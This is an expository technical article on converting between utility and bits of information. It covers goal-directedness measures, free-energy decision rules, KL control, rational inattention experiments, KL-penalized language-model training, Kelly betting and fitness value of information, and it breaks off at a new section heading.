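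The calculation starts with a utility function u. An agent that pursues u might be good or bad at it, so for every expected utility it could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this is π_β(d), a softmax over the expected utilities of the actions d with an inverse temperature of β. A large β describes a competent agent, and a β of zero describes one that acts at random. The score is the accuracy of the best of these policies, compared with guessing evenly among the n actions:

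MEG = max_β E[log π_β(d)] − log(1/n),

where the average is over the system's actual actions. If there are several decisions, their contributions add up.

In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. It goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and u is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction has a β of ln 2 and an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for giving each square equal odds. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.278 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

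Doubling all the utilities halves the best β and leaves the policy the same, so the score doesn't change. If β were fixed at 1, the score would depend on the scale. Doubling the utilities would then raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for the mouse that always finds the cheese, but lower it from −0.53 to −0.82 for the mouse that finds it 80% of the time.

For a single choice, MEG is closely related to Garrabrant's proposal. The best-fitting softmax policy has the same expected utility as the observed behaviour, and its logarithm is a linear function of utility, so MEG equals the KL divergence of that policy from random action. If the baseline is random action, this is also the smallest D(p′‖p) that achieves the same expected utility. The switch agent scores 0.531 bits, and would score 1 bit if it got A every time.

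But MEG does not distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. An agent that gets A only 10% of the time also scores 0.531 bits for wanting A, since it avoids A as reliably as the other agent obtains it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance.

If the system's utility function is unknown, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of some target variable. The paper proves that if an agent's decisions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting for the distant result.

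### Tests on a grid

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes blows it upwards. The goal is worth +10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

In one experiment, the agent moved at random a fixed fraction of the time and otherwise made the best move. Its score for pursuing the true reward was 2.4 nats with 10% random moves, 0.20 with 50%, and 0.001 with 80%. The scores were higher when a neural network was used to search for the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour, falling from 26.1 nats at 10% to 2.9 at 50%.

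The other experiment used optimal policies and made the goal easier by enlarging it from one square to four. The score for pursuing the true reward fell from 37.8 nats to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies do well. The score with an unknown utility function stayed between 32 and 36 nats because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those were its goal.

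The two experiments show how much the score depends on the type of mistake. The optimal policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 nats, and making 10% of its moves random reduced this to 2.4. A softmax policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas a random move is as likely to go off the cliff as to waste a turn. This probably explains why the softmax policy predicted the agent so badly, even though the agent made the best move at least 90% of the time.

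### Choices that remain

A measure that doesn't depend on the unit of utility can still depend on other arbitrary choices. If the switch agent has one button for each position and gets A 90% of the time, it scores 0.531 bits. Adding a second button that also sets the switch to A reduces the score to 0.216 bits, even though the agent has the same goal and gets A just as often. The score falls because pressing buttons at random would now give A two times in three.

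MacDermott and colleagues discuss similar problems with the choice of variables. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the highest possible score for goal-directedness towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is wide enough, so they say measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. A system may also score low because nobody thought of the variable it pursues. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. Computing MEG requires running other policies in the environment and may be infeasible for large problems.

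Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour. MEG gives every policy a score of zero in this case. That is reasonable if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because nothing the mouse does could reveal whether it wants the black hole.

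Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about the level of detail is harder to answer. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes, and these goals can have different scores. They also point out that with two mice in the grid, predicting one may require a model of what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become intractable. They see the score as a measure of how well a formal model fits a system. That description of MEG is fair, because its number of bits has a definite meaning only after someone chooses the variables and the possible actions.

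Later work has moved away from bits. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 0 means random performance and 1 means full goal-directedness. In a task about building towers of blocks, a model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does its best. The switch agent would also score 1 if a faulty lever made the switch fail 10% of the time. The simplest measure of this kind divides the agent's gain over random performance by the largest gain its capabilities allow, so it is a rescaled expected utility of the kind Proposition 1 describes.

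*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of a model's internal representations. The behavioural tests change the environment in controlled ways to see whether the agent still pursues its goal. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested both approaches for telling a system's real goals from goals that only fit its behaviour in one environment.

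## What a bit of information processing costs in utility

Utility can also keep its own unit, with each bit of information processing counted as a loss in that unit. An agent that thinks longer, looks more closely or breaks with a habit usually gets better results, but the extra processing uses up time, energy or attention. If each bit reduces utility by a known amount, the agent can subtract that loss from the benefit and stop when another bit would lose more utility than it gains.

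### The free-energy rule

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from one probability distribution to another. The default policy, p₀, describes what the agent would do without deliberating, and p describes what it does after deliberating. The amount of processing is the KL divergence of p from p₀, and the agent chooses p to maximize

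Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) ln (p(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence in nats, and 1/β is the amount of utility subtracted for each nat. Physicists would recognize the whole expression as a difference in free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from nearly the same requirements they used for their 2010 reward, but here it measures the information processing that a change of behaviour requires, and a separate function U represents what the agent wants.

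To find the best policy, let

p*(x) = p₀(x)·e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(x′)·e^(βU(x′)).

Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β)·[ln(p*(x)/p₀(x)) + ln Z]. Putting this in place of U(x) turns the quantity to be maximized into

(1/β)·[ln Z − D(p‖p*)].

The divergence is smallest when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy. This policy is a softmax that also weights each option by its default probability, and its net value is (1/β)·ln Z.

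As β goes to infinity, the utility lost per bit falls to zero and the agent always takes the best option. The agent follows its default as β goes to zero, because the loss per bit grows without limit. Ortega and Braun also use negative values of β to model what an agent expects from its surroundings. As β goes to minus infinity, the agent expects the worst possible outcome, as if an adversary were choosing it.

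### The switch at a price

Suppose β is ln 9, about 2.197, in the switch example. The factor e^(βU) is then 9 for A and 1 for B, so the agent gets A 90% of the time. One bit costs ln 2/ln 9 = 0.3155 units of utility. The table gives the net result for four policies.

| Chance of A | Expected utility | Bits spent | Cost in utility | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.0374 | 0.6626 |
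| 90% | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.1675 | 0.7325 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.3155 | 0.6845 |

Going from 90% to certainty would add 0.1 to expected utility and cost 0.148, so the agent does better to accept some failures.

If the stakes really increase, so that the utilities become 10 and 0 while a bit still costs 0.3155, the agent fails only about once in 3.5 billion tries. If the utilities are only rewritten in a smaller unit, the cost of a bit must also become 3.155, and the agent behaves as before and still uses 0.531 bits. The rule therefore avoids the scaling objection to Wentworth's code, but only by adding a second number in the same arbitrary unit.

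A separate default also helps when an agent wants something it seldom gets. Suppose the switch is stiff and the default gives A only 10% of the time. The agent multiplies the 1-to-9 odds of A by nine, so it gets A half the time and uses 0.737 bits. Under Ortega and Braun's earlier reward, A and B would be equally desirable because they are now equally likely. With a separate default, the agent still values A at 1 and B at 0.

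### Can an agent follow the rule?

An agent that had to calculate the best use of its limited resources would face a harder problem than the one it started with. Herbert Simon, who studied decisions under such limits in the 1950s, proposed that people settle for an option that is good enough. Ortega and Braun suggest a similar procedure, in which the agent draws options at random, keeps the best one so far and stops when its resources run out. In one of their examples, with ten possible values and a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is about 35.

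For the switch, three draws from the default include A at least once 87.5% of the time, and four draws 93.75%. Taking more draws has an effect similar to raising β, but the match is loose. The best of three draws depends only on how the agent ranks the options, so the result is the same whether A is slightly or vastly better than B, whereas the softmax depends on the size of the difference.

The KL divergence is also a poor measure of computation in the everyday sense. If the default is to answer a yes-or-no question by coin toss, always answering correctly has a divergence of one bit, whether the question is about today's weather or an unsolved problem in mathematics. Ortega and Braun leave it to future work to relate this measure to the time and memory an algorithm needs.

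*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) calls the trade-off one particular model of bounded rationality. It compares the curve of best trade-offs to the rate-distortion curve in information theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to send a message with a given amount of error. Even if nobody knows how much utility to subtract for each bit, the curve still shows that a policy must diverge from the default by at least 0.531 bits to get A 90% of the time.

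### Steering a system that drifts

Control engineers apply the same trade-off to machines that move. In a method due to Emanuel Todorov, known as KL control, the default is the system's passive dynamics, meaning how it would drift if nobody steered it. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* sets out the problem one step at a time. If l(x) is the immediate cost of state x and V(x) is the lowest total cost from there on, then

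V(x) = min { l(x) + D(p‖p₀) + E_p[V(x′)] },

where x′ is the next state, p₀ gives its probabilities under drift, and the controller chooses p.

Each step is the free-energy problem with costs instead of utilities, so the solution is again a softmax. Substituting it gives V(x) = l(x) − ln Σ p₀(x′)·e^(−V(x′)). With z(x) = e^(−V(x)), this becomes

z(x) = e^(−l(x)) · Σ p₀(x′)·z(x′).

The equation is linear in z, so planning requires only weighted averages instead of the usual search for the best action in every state.

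Suppose a walker takes two steps and drifts left or right with equal probability each time. Ending two steps to the right costs nothing, and ending anywhere else costs ln 9. After the second step, z is 1 at the zero-cost position and 1/9 elsewhere. After the first step, it is 5/9 on the right and 1/9 on the left, and at the start it is 1/3. The controller multiplies the probability of each drift by z for the next state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The walker therefore goes right with probability 5/6 on the first step and, if it does, with probability 9/10 on the second. It reaches the zero-cost position 75% of the time instead of 25%. This raises the odds from 1:3 to 3:1, the same factor of nine as for the switch.

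Todorov's formula has no separate factor for converting nats into utility because the engineer has already expressed the costs in nats. A penalty of ln 9 for missing the target means that missing it is as bad as using ln 9 nats of control. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* includes the factor explicitly. Its agent maximizes reward minus λ times the divergence from a default policy, where λ converts the divergence into units of reward. The agent can never take a step that has zero probability under the default policy, because the divergence would then be infinite.

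In some machines, the penalty in nats for an action depends on random noise. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies Todorov's method to a mobile robot whose motion combines passive dynamics, the robot's own actions and noise. If an action of strength u lasts for a short time h and the noise has strength σ, the penalty is the divergence from the passive dynamics, which is h·u²/(2σ²) nats. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same action, because a system with less noise is much less likely to move that way by chance.

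### Paying for attention

In economics, Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention uses the same structure to describe people who could learn more before choosing but may not find it worthwhile. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), an agent observes the world through a channel of limited capacity, so its actions can depend on only a limited number of bits. The limit has an effect similar to that of an adjustment cost, which might make firms slow to change their prices. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2005) applies the limit to a person deciding how much to save over two periods.

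Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, replace the fixed limit with a price. Their agent doesn't know what each option will pay, but can investigate first, in any way it likes. It pays λ for each unit of mutual information between its choice and the true payoffs. If the true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, it chooses option i with probability

P(i|v) = P₀(i)·e^(v_i/λ) / Σ P₀(j)·e^(v_j/λ).

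This is the free-energy rule with β = 1/λ, except that P₀ is now the agent's average behaviour over all the situations it might face. The agent also chooses P₀, so no one has to specify a default for it.

Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which of two levers sets the switch to A. Each lever is right half the time, so the agent pulls each equally often. If λ is 1/ln 9 per nat, the agent investigates enough to pull the right lever 90% of the time. It acquires 0.531 bits about the toss and nets 0.7325, the same as when it could set the switch directly. If the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed fee each, Matějka and McKay's cost is proportional to the expected number of questions.

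Choosing P₀ also prevents duplicate options from changing the result. In the ordinary switch example, adding a second button for A and keeping the default uniform over buttons would raise the chance of A from 90% to 94.7%. Matějka and McKay's agent ignores an option that it knows to be a copy of another. In their example, a commuter chooses between a train, a red bus and a blue bus. If the commuter knows that the two buses are equally fast, having the blue bus as an option doesn't change the chance of taking the train.

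### Testing the price on people

The theory has a sharp consequence for somebody who must guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, with a reward of w for being right. If the cost is proportional to mutual information, as in what economists call the Shannon model, then

ln (accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = w/λ.

A person's accuracy at one reward therefore determines λ, and with it the person's accuracy at every other reward.

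*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) tested this with 100 red and blue balls on a screen. In one experiment, 52 people had to decide whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could always be right. The reward for a correct answer was 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each person faced each reward 50 times. The points were chances of winning $40, because expected utility is proportional to the probability of a prize but may not be proportional to money.

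Average accuracy rose from 67% for a reward of 5 points to 75% for a reward of 95. People were more attentive when the reward was larger, and the behavior of 81% of them was consistent with some cost of information. But accuracy rose far more slowly than the Shannon model predicts. An accuracy of 67% for 5 points implies a cost of about 5 points per bit, and at that cost the model predicts fewer than one error in 100,000 for 95 points. The actual accuracy of 75% implies a cost of about 60 points per bit.

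Averaging over people with different costs could by itself make the response to rewards look too slow, so Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels for each person. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than the Shannon model allows, and 8 showed a faster one. An earlier experiment in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also found that people respond less to incentives than this model implies.

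A second experiment tested whether people adjust their attention. Dean and Neligh offered 28 people a sure 50 points or an option that paid slightly more in one state and less in the other. Few had reason to look closely. They then added a third option, which paid 100 points in the state where the second option was worse, and nothing in the other. This made looking worthwhile, and looking often revealed that the second option was best. In the state where it paid more, people chose it 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3%. If people's attention had stayed the same, adding an option could not have made an existing one more popular.

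A third experiment, with 54 people, varied how likely each state was beforehand. The Shannon model predicts that when these odds change, people who still find looking worthwhile should end up just as confident as they did under the old odds, and the others should stop looking. The first prediction held fairly well, with a significant difference in only one of six comparisons. The second did worse, as only about 30% of the people who should have stopped looking and always given the likelier answer did so.

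In the fourth experiment, 23 people judged which side of a threshold the number of red balls fell on. A correct answer paid $10 however close the number was to the threshold. Mutual information doesn't depend on how similar the possibilities look, so under the Shannon model telling 50 balls from 51 is as hard as telling 50 from 60, and people should be equally accurate in every case. They made more mistakes near the threshold, and each additional ball of distance raised accuracy by about three percentage points.

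No constant cost per bit fits these results. In the experiment with different rewards, Dean and Neligh got a much better fit when the cost grew as roughly the fourth power of mutual information, so that doubling the information multiplied the cost by about 19. When they fitted the threshold experiment alone, the best power was 0.94, close to the Shannon model's 1, though that experiment did not vary the reward. To explain the mistakes near the threshold, they added a separate cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart. In the final version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dean and Neligh (2023) also reject costs that are linear in Shannon entropy.

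Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, replaces the KL divergence with a family of divergences that includes it as the case α = −1. He reanalysed Dean and Neligh's data, letting the utility cost of information differ from person to person, and estimated α at around 3. With that value, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should be right about 91% of the time for 95 points. This is still above the observed average of 75%, but that average includes people with very different costs, some of whom hardly looked, whatever the reward.

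The evidence against the Shannon model doesn't show which model should replace it. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) proves that a broad class of costs can reproduce almost any pattern in which accuracy rises with reward, and that for a given prior many costs in the class fit the same pattern. In *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, Dewan and Neligh (2019) varied rewards in much finer steps. Most people's performance didn't fall as rewards rose, but the evidence was mixed on whether costs are continuous and increase ever more steeply. For perceptual tasks, *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) bases the cost on Fisher information, which measures how well a signal distinguishes a stimulus from very similar ones.

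### Reward as a log-ratio in language models

Designers of AI systems can impose the free-energy rule instead of testing whether it holds. One way to train a language model on human preferences starts from an existing model, p₀, and rewards answers that people like. If reward were the only aim, training could turn the model into one that repeats a few high-scoring answers. The designer therefore subtracts a penalty of b for every nat by which the new model, p, diverges from the old one. With b = 1/β, the best new model for a given prompt is the softmax p*, and solving its formula for the reward of an answer y gives

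r(y) = b · ln (p*(y)/p₀(y)) + b · ln Z.

Apart from a constant, an answer's reward is the natural logarithm of the factor by which training multiplied its probability, times the utility equivalent to one nat. If training makes one answer eight times as probable and leaves another's probability unchanged, the first answer's reward is higher by three times the utility equivalent to one bit.

Direct preference optimization, a training method from 2023, uses this formula to avoid building a separate reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the method assumes that the odds that they prefer one depend on the difference in reward. The term b·ln Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels out, and the difference in reward depends only on the two log-ratios. The method can therefore adjust the language model directly to fit the comparisons. But Z can differ from one prompt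 to another, so the log-ratios alone aren't enough to tell whether a good answer to one question is worth more than a good answer to another.

In the switch example, the log-ratio is 0.848 bits for A and −2.322 bits for B, a difference of 3.170 bits. Each bit corresponds to 0.3155 units of utility, so this equals the original utility difference of 1. Ortega and Braun's 2010 reward gives the same difference in bits when the default is uniform. But the stone has the maximum reward under their definition and a log-ratio of zero, because it would also have stayed in place by default.

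The formula recovers the reward only if training has reached the best policy and b is known. Without knowing the penalty, someone comparing the two models could explain the same change by a small reward with a small penalty or a large reward with a large penalty.

### What sets the price

In language-model training, the designer chooses b. A higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point but limits how far training can raise the reward. b is the amount of reward the designer will give up to avoid a nat of change, and it needn't correspond to any resource the model uses.

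In experiments, the utility cost of a bit is meant to be a property of the person, but it varies with the task. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) lets it depend on how the information is presented, because a clear layout makes it easier to learn which option is better. Dean and Neligh's participants also differed widely. Some were close to 100% accurate for a reward of 5 points, while others were near 50% for a reward of 95.

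We cannot infer the absolute price from behaviour alone. Matějka and McKay point out that multiplying all payoffs by a constant c has the same effect on choices as dividing the price of information by c. Observing the switch agent therefore shows only that the step from B to A is worth 3.170 times the price of a bit. An agent with utilities of 10 and 0 and a price of 3.155 would behave identically. The price converts bits into utility for one agent on one utility scale, so it cannot be used to compare that agent's utility with anyone else's.

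Physics sets a minimum energy for processing one bit of information. Ortega and Braun consider a single molecule in a box, kept at a constant temperature T, with a piston that pushes the molecule into one half. This fixes one bit, the molecule's position, and takes at least kT·ln 2 of work (k is Boltzmann's constant), which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Turning over a coin, closing a door or reversing a train can also fix one bit, but each takes a different, larger amount of work. How much utility a joule is worth to an agent depends on what else the agent could do with it.

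## Value as a growth rate bounded by information

An agent uses resources to process information and can gain resources by acting on it. In one setting, where the agent reinvests all its gains, those gains can be measured in bits without choosing a conversion rate. The agent's resources grow by some factor each round, and the base-2 logarithm of that factor is the growth in bits.

### Kelly's gambler

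Shannon had shown that, with a suitable code, a noisy channel can carry a certain number of bits per symbol almost without error. Engineers also applied this rate to systems such as radar, where nobody encodes anything. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered this unjustified without further analysis. Von Neumann's theory allows one to assign utilities to a channel's errors, but those utilities would generally depend on things outside the channel, and their average would not match Shannon's rate. Kelly looked for a real situation in which the rate would matter without anyone choosing utilities first.

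Kelly considered a gambler with a private wire who learns the results of baseball games while other people are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire makes no errors, the gambler bets all his money on each game and doubles it each time. After N games he has 2ᴺ times his starting capital, a growth rate of one bit per game.

Suppose now that a bettor wagers on the switch, which is equally likely to be at A or B, after a tip that is right 90% of the time. Staking everything each round still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per round and reaches 357 times the starting amount after ten rounds. But that average combines a 35% chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount with a 65% chance of having nothing, and a bettor who keeps staking everything forever is certain to lose it all.

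If the bettor instead stakes a fraction f of the current capital in each round, W wins and L losses turn V₀ into

V = (1 + f)^W · (1 − f)^L · V₀.

Over a long run, the bettor wins 90% of the rounds, so the growth per round approaches

G = 0.9 · log₂(1 + f) + 0.1 · log₂(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9/(1 + f) = 0.1/(1 − f), so the best f is 0.8. G is then 0.531 bits, which is also the mutual information between the tip and the position of the switch. Capital grows by about 44% per round, and nine wins and one loss multiply it by 39.7. G falls to 0.363 bits if the stake is 40% and to 0.229 bits if it is 99%. G depends only on the ratio V/V₀, so it is the same in cents and dollars.

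Kelly also allowed for any number of possible results. If a dollar on result x returns o(x) dollars, and the bettor puts a fraction b(x|y) of the capital on x after receiving tip y, then

G = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [b(x|y) · o(x)].

The logarithm separates the stakes from the odds, so the odds don't affect which stakes are best. The best stakes are the probabilities p(x|y), for the same reason that the best code is the one built for the true distribution. If the odds are fair, so that o(x) = 1/p(x), the growth rate becomes the mutual information:

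G = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x|y)/p(x)] = I(X; Y).

A bookmaker's mistakes also add to the bettor's growth rate. If the bookmaker thinks A is 80% likely and pays 1.25 on A and 5 on B, a bettor without a tip can still gain 0.322 bits per round by splitting the capital evenly. The tip adds its usual 0.531 bits. But if the bookmaker hears the tip too and adjusts the odds before each round, the bettor gains nothing.

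The bits measure how fast information can multiply money, regardless of where anyone would like the switch to be. A tip that is wrong 90% of the time is worth as much as one that is right 90% of the time, because the bettor can bet against it.

### A bound for any market

Most investments don't work like a bet at fair odds. In *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988), Barron and Cover considered an investor who divides wealth among stocks whose prices all change at random. They proved that information Y about the price changes X can raise the investor's best growth rate by at most I(X; Y). Each bit can therefore at most double the resulting wealth.

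The proof starts with the loss caused by a wrong model. Suppose price changes follow P but the investor believes Q. Let S_P and S_Q be the factors by which wealth grows under the portfolios that are best for P and for Q. Because the second portfolio is the best one for Q, the expected value of S_P/S_Q under Q is at most 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

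E_P[log₂(S_P/S_Q)] ≤ D(P‖Q) + log₂ E_Q[S_P/S_Q] ≤ D(P‖Q).

A wrong model therefore reduces growth by at most its KL divergence from the truth. If P is the probabilities after a tip and Q is those before it, averaging over the possible tips gives the bound on information. The first result also covers an investor who has to learn the probabilities from past prices. An investor whose estimates get close enough to the truth has as high a long-run growth rate as one who knew the probabilities from the start.

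A bookmaker's cut keeps the growth rate below the bound that Kelly's bettor reaches. If a winning bet on the switch returns only 1.8 times the stake, the best growth rate with the 90% tip falls to 0.411 bits. A tip that is right 55% of the time carries 0.007 bits and is worth nothing at those odds, because any bet would lose money on average. Barron and Cover give an example in which a full bit of information is worthless. One stock always keeps its price, while another falls to either half or three-quarters of its price with equal probability. Knowing which fall is coming doesn't help, because nobody should own the second stock in either case.

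### The value of a cue to a seed

The number of an organism's descendants also compounds. Desert annuals get one chance to reproduce after they germinate, and in a dry year they may leave no seeds. In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) calculated what a cue about the coming year is worth to a lineage in such conditions.

In their simplest model, one type of plant leaves seven offspring in one kind of year and none in the other, while a second type leaves none in the first kind of year and 3.5 in the second. A lineage that produces only one type will die out. It grows fastest if the shares of the two types equal the probabilities of the two kinds of year, whatever the numbers of offspring. With p(e) as the probability of year e, x(e) as the share of plants suited to it and d(e) as their number of offspring, the growth rate is

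Σ p(e) · log₂ d(e) − H(p) − D(p‖x).

Uncertainty about the year reduces the growth rate by the year's entropy, and a poor mix of types reduces it further by a KL divergence. A cue that always revealed the year in advance would raise the growth rate by the full entropy.

In a milder model, plants of the wrong type leave one offspring instead of none, and plants of the right type leave five or three, depending on the kind of year. If the two kinds of year are equally likely, a perfect cue carries one bit but adds only 0.646 bits of growth, since plants of the wrong type still leave offspring. A weaker cue, which changes the even odds to 70% or 30%, carries 0.119 bits and adds the same amount of growth. With or without this weaker cue, the lineage does best by producing both types. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that in their model the value of a cue never exceeds the mutual information,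 and equals it whenever the lineage can match its effective bets to the probabilities by mixing types.

This upper limit is compatible with their remark that information about sunrise on Mars is useless to almost every species on Earth, although it may contain as many bits as information about sunrise here. A cue can be worth less than the limit set by the number of bits it contains.

The limit also assumes that all members of a generation experience the same year and the same cue. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) showed that signals which organisms sense individually are worth more on average than their mutual information, because the organisms that happen to get better signals leave more descendants. For example, suppose two environments are equally likely, a mismatch is fatal, and each cell receives its own independent signal, which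 is right 90% of the time. If every cell follows its signal, 90% of a large population survives in either environment, compared with half if the cells have no signals. The gain is log₂ 1.8, or 0.848 bits, although each signal carries only 0.531 bits. The population receives many signals, and its gain is still below the one bit of uncertainty about the environment.

### Samuelson's objection

Natural selection favours fast-growing lineages whether or not any organism wants growth, but a gambler might have other goals. Kelly acknowledged that if a game ends after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He argued for maximizing the growth rate because, in an endless game, a gambler who does so will almost surely get ahead of one who always stakes a different fraction, and then stay ahead.

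The economist Paul Samuelson accepted this but argued, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, that being virtually certain to end up richer doesn't make a strategy the best one for any finite number of bets. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 article, he conceded that if he follows his own taste for risk, the growth maximizer will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me".

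A cautious bettor, for instance, might have the utility function −1/w, where w is final wealth. With the 90% tip, this bettor maximizes expected utility by staking 50% in every round, however many rounds remain, because each round multiplies the expected value of 1/w by a factor that depends only on the stake. The bettor's capital grows by 0.426 bits per round and will almost certainly fall far behind that of a bettor who stakes 80%. But the cautious bettor loses less in the unlikely event of many wrong tips, and −1/w gives those cases so much weight that they outweigh all the others, even in a long game.

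Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's strategy but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He illustrates one of them with a simulation in which an investor starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. The Kelly strategy multiplied the capital more than a hundredfold in 166 of 1,000 runs, but its worst run ended with 18, a loss of 98%. Halving every stake reduced the median result from 17,269 to 8,043 and gave a hundredfold gain in only one run, but it also reduced the number of runs that ended without a profit from 130 to 46. Ziemba recommends smaller stakes like these to investors who want more security.

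The mathematics is mostly undisputed, and Samuelson's objection succeeds against growth as a general measure of value. A growth rate in bits gives an agent's expected utility only if its utility is the logarithm of its wealth. Even then, multiplying that utility by ten would leave the agent's preferences unchanged, so the preferences don't determine the unit. The unit comes from wealth, with one bit corresponding to a doubling.

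### Time averages and preferences

The physicist Ole Peters argues that the case for maximizing growth is stronger than this. A quantity is ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over a long time. The wealth of a bettor who stakes everything on the 90% tip is not ergodic, because it grows 1.8-fold per round on average over all possible outcomes but falls to zero in nearly every long run. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) claims that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity indiscriminately, and that many puzzles in economics disappear without this assumption. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) proposes instead that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. For a bettor who reinvests, this means maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. If gains add up instead of compounding,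 it means maximizing expected gain.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' Views on the Ergodicity Problem*, replied that Peters and his collaborators criticize the expected utility model and, on that basis, all of economics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not require averages over outcomes to match averages over time. Its conditions concern preferences among lotteries and apply equally to a choice made only once. A participant quoted in *Meetup Notes* suspects Peters of begging the question, since assuming that people want the highest growth rate implies that they maximize the logarithm of wealth.

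The suspicion is justified about values. The bettor with a utility of −1/w knows that capital follows a single path through time, and still prefers to stake 50%. Peters's argument does explain why an average over outcomes is a bad guide to where a compounding investment will end up, and it might predict how people behave. Exploring Economics' *The ergodicity problem in economics* notes that many critics find the approach either unoriginal or too simplistic, and describes its merits as undecided.

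### A bit without reinvestment

Kelly imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. The 90% tip carries 0.531 bits whatever the stakes, but its dollar value depends on them. At even odds, it is worth 80 cents a week to this gambler, and it would be worth $800 a week if his limit were $1,000. If there were instead a one-time prize of $10 million for correctly naming the position of the switch, the tip would add $4 million to his expected winnings.

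A tip can also have no value. Suppose the switch is at A 90% of the time, and a tip changes this probability to either 98% or 82%. A gambler with one dollar to bet at even odds will bet on A either way, so the tip is worth nothing. A bettor who reinvests would adjust the stake and gain 0.058 bits per round.

How much an agent would pay for information also depends on its attitude to risk. *A Normalized Value for Information Purchases* (Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano, 2016) ranks purchases, each a piece of information and its cost, for agents with different wealth and preferences. A purchase's index is the value of a at which an agent with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility for wealth w is −e^(−aw), would be indifferent between buying and declining. A larger a means a more cautious agent. If an agent that likes information less accepts one purchase, an agent that likes it more should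 accept any purchase with a higher index.

If the agent may bet any amount on the switch at even odds, the best stake after the 90% tip is (ln 3)/a, and the agent will pay up to 0.511/a for the tip. With an a of 0.001 per dollar, the stake is $1,099 and the maximum price is $511. An agent ten times as cautious stakes $110 and pays up to $51. If the tip costs $100, its index is 0.0051. No price would be too high for a tip that was always right, because the agent could bet any amount without risk. The index is a level of risk aversion, so it can rank purchases without assigning a price to a bit.

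Payments can be designed to give information a constant price per bit without reinvestment. In a prediction market with a logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives the actual result a probability r is paid b·ln r, minus the same score for a starting forecast. According to *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, the value of extra information is b times the mutual information. With b at $100, the 90% tip carries 0.368 nats and earns $36.80 on average. The market's sponsor sets this price by choosing the subsidy b.

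### Qian's theory of value

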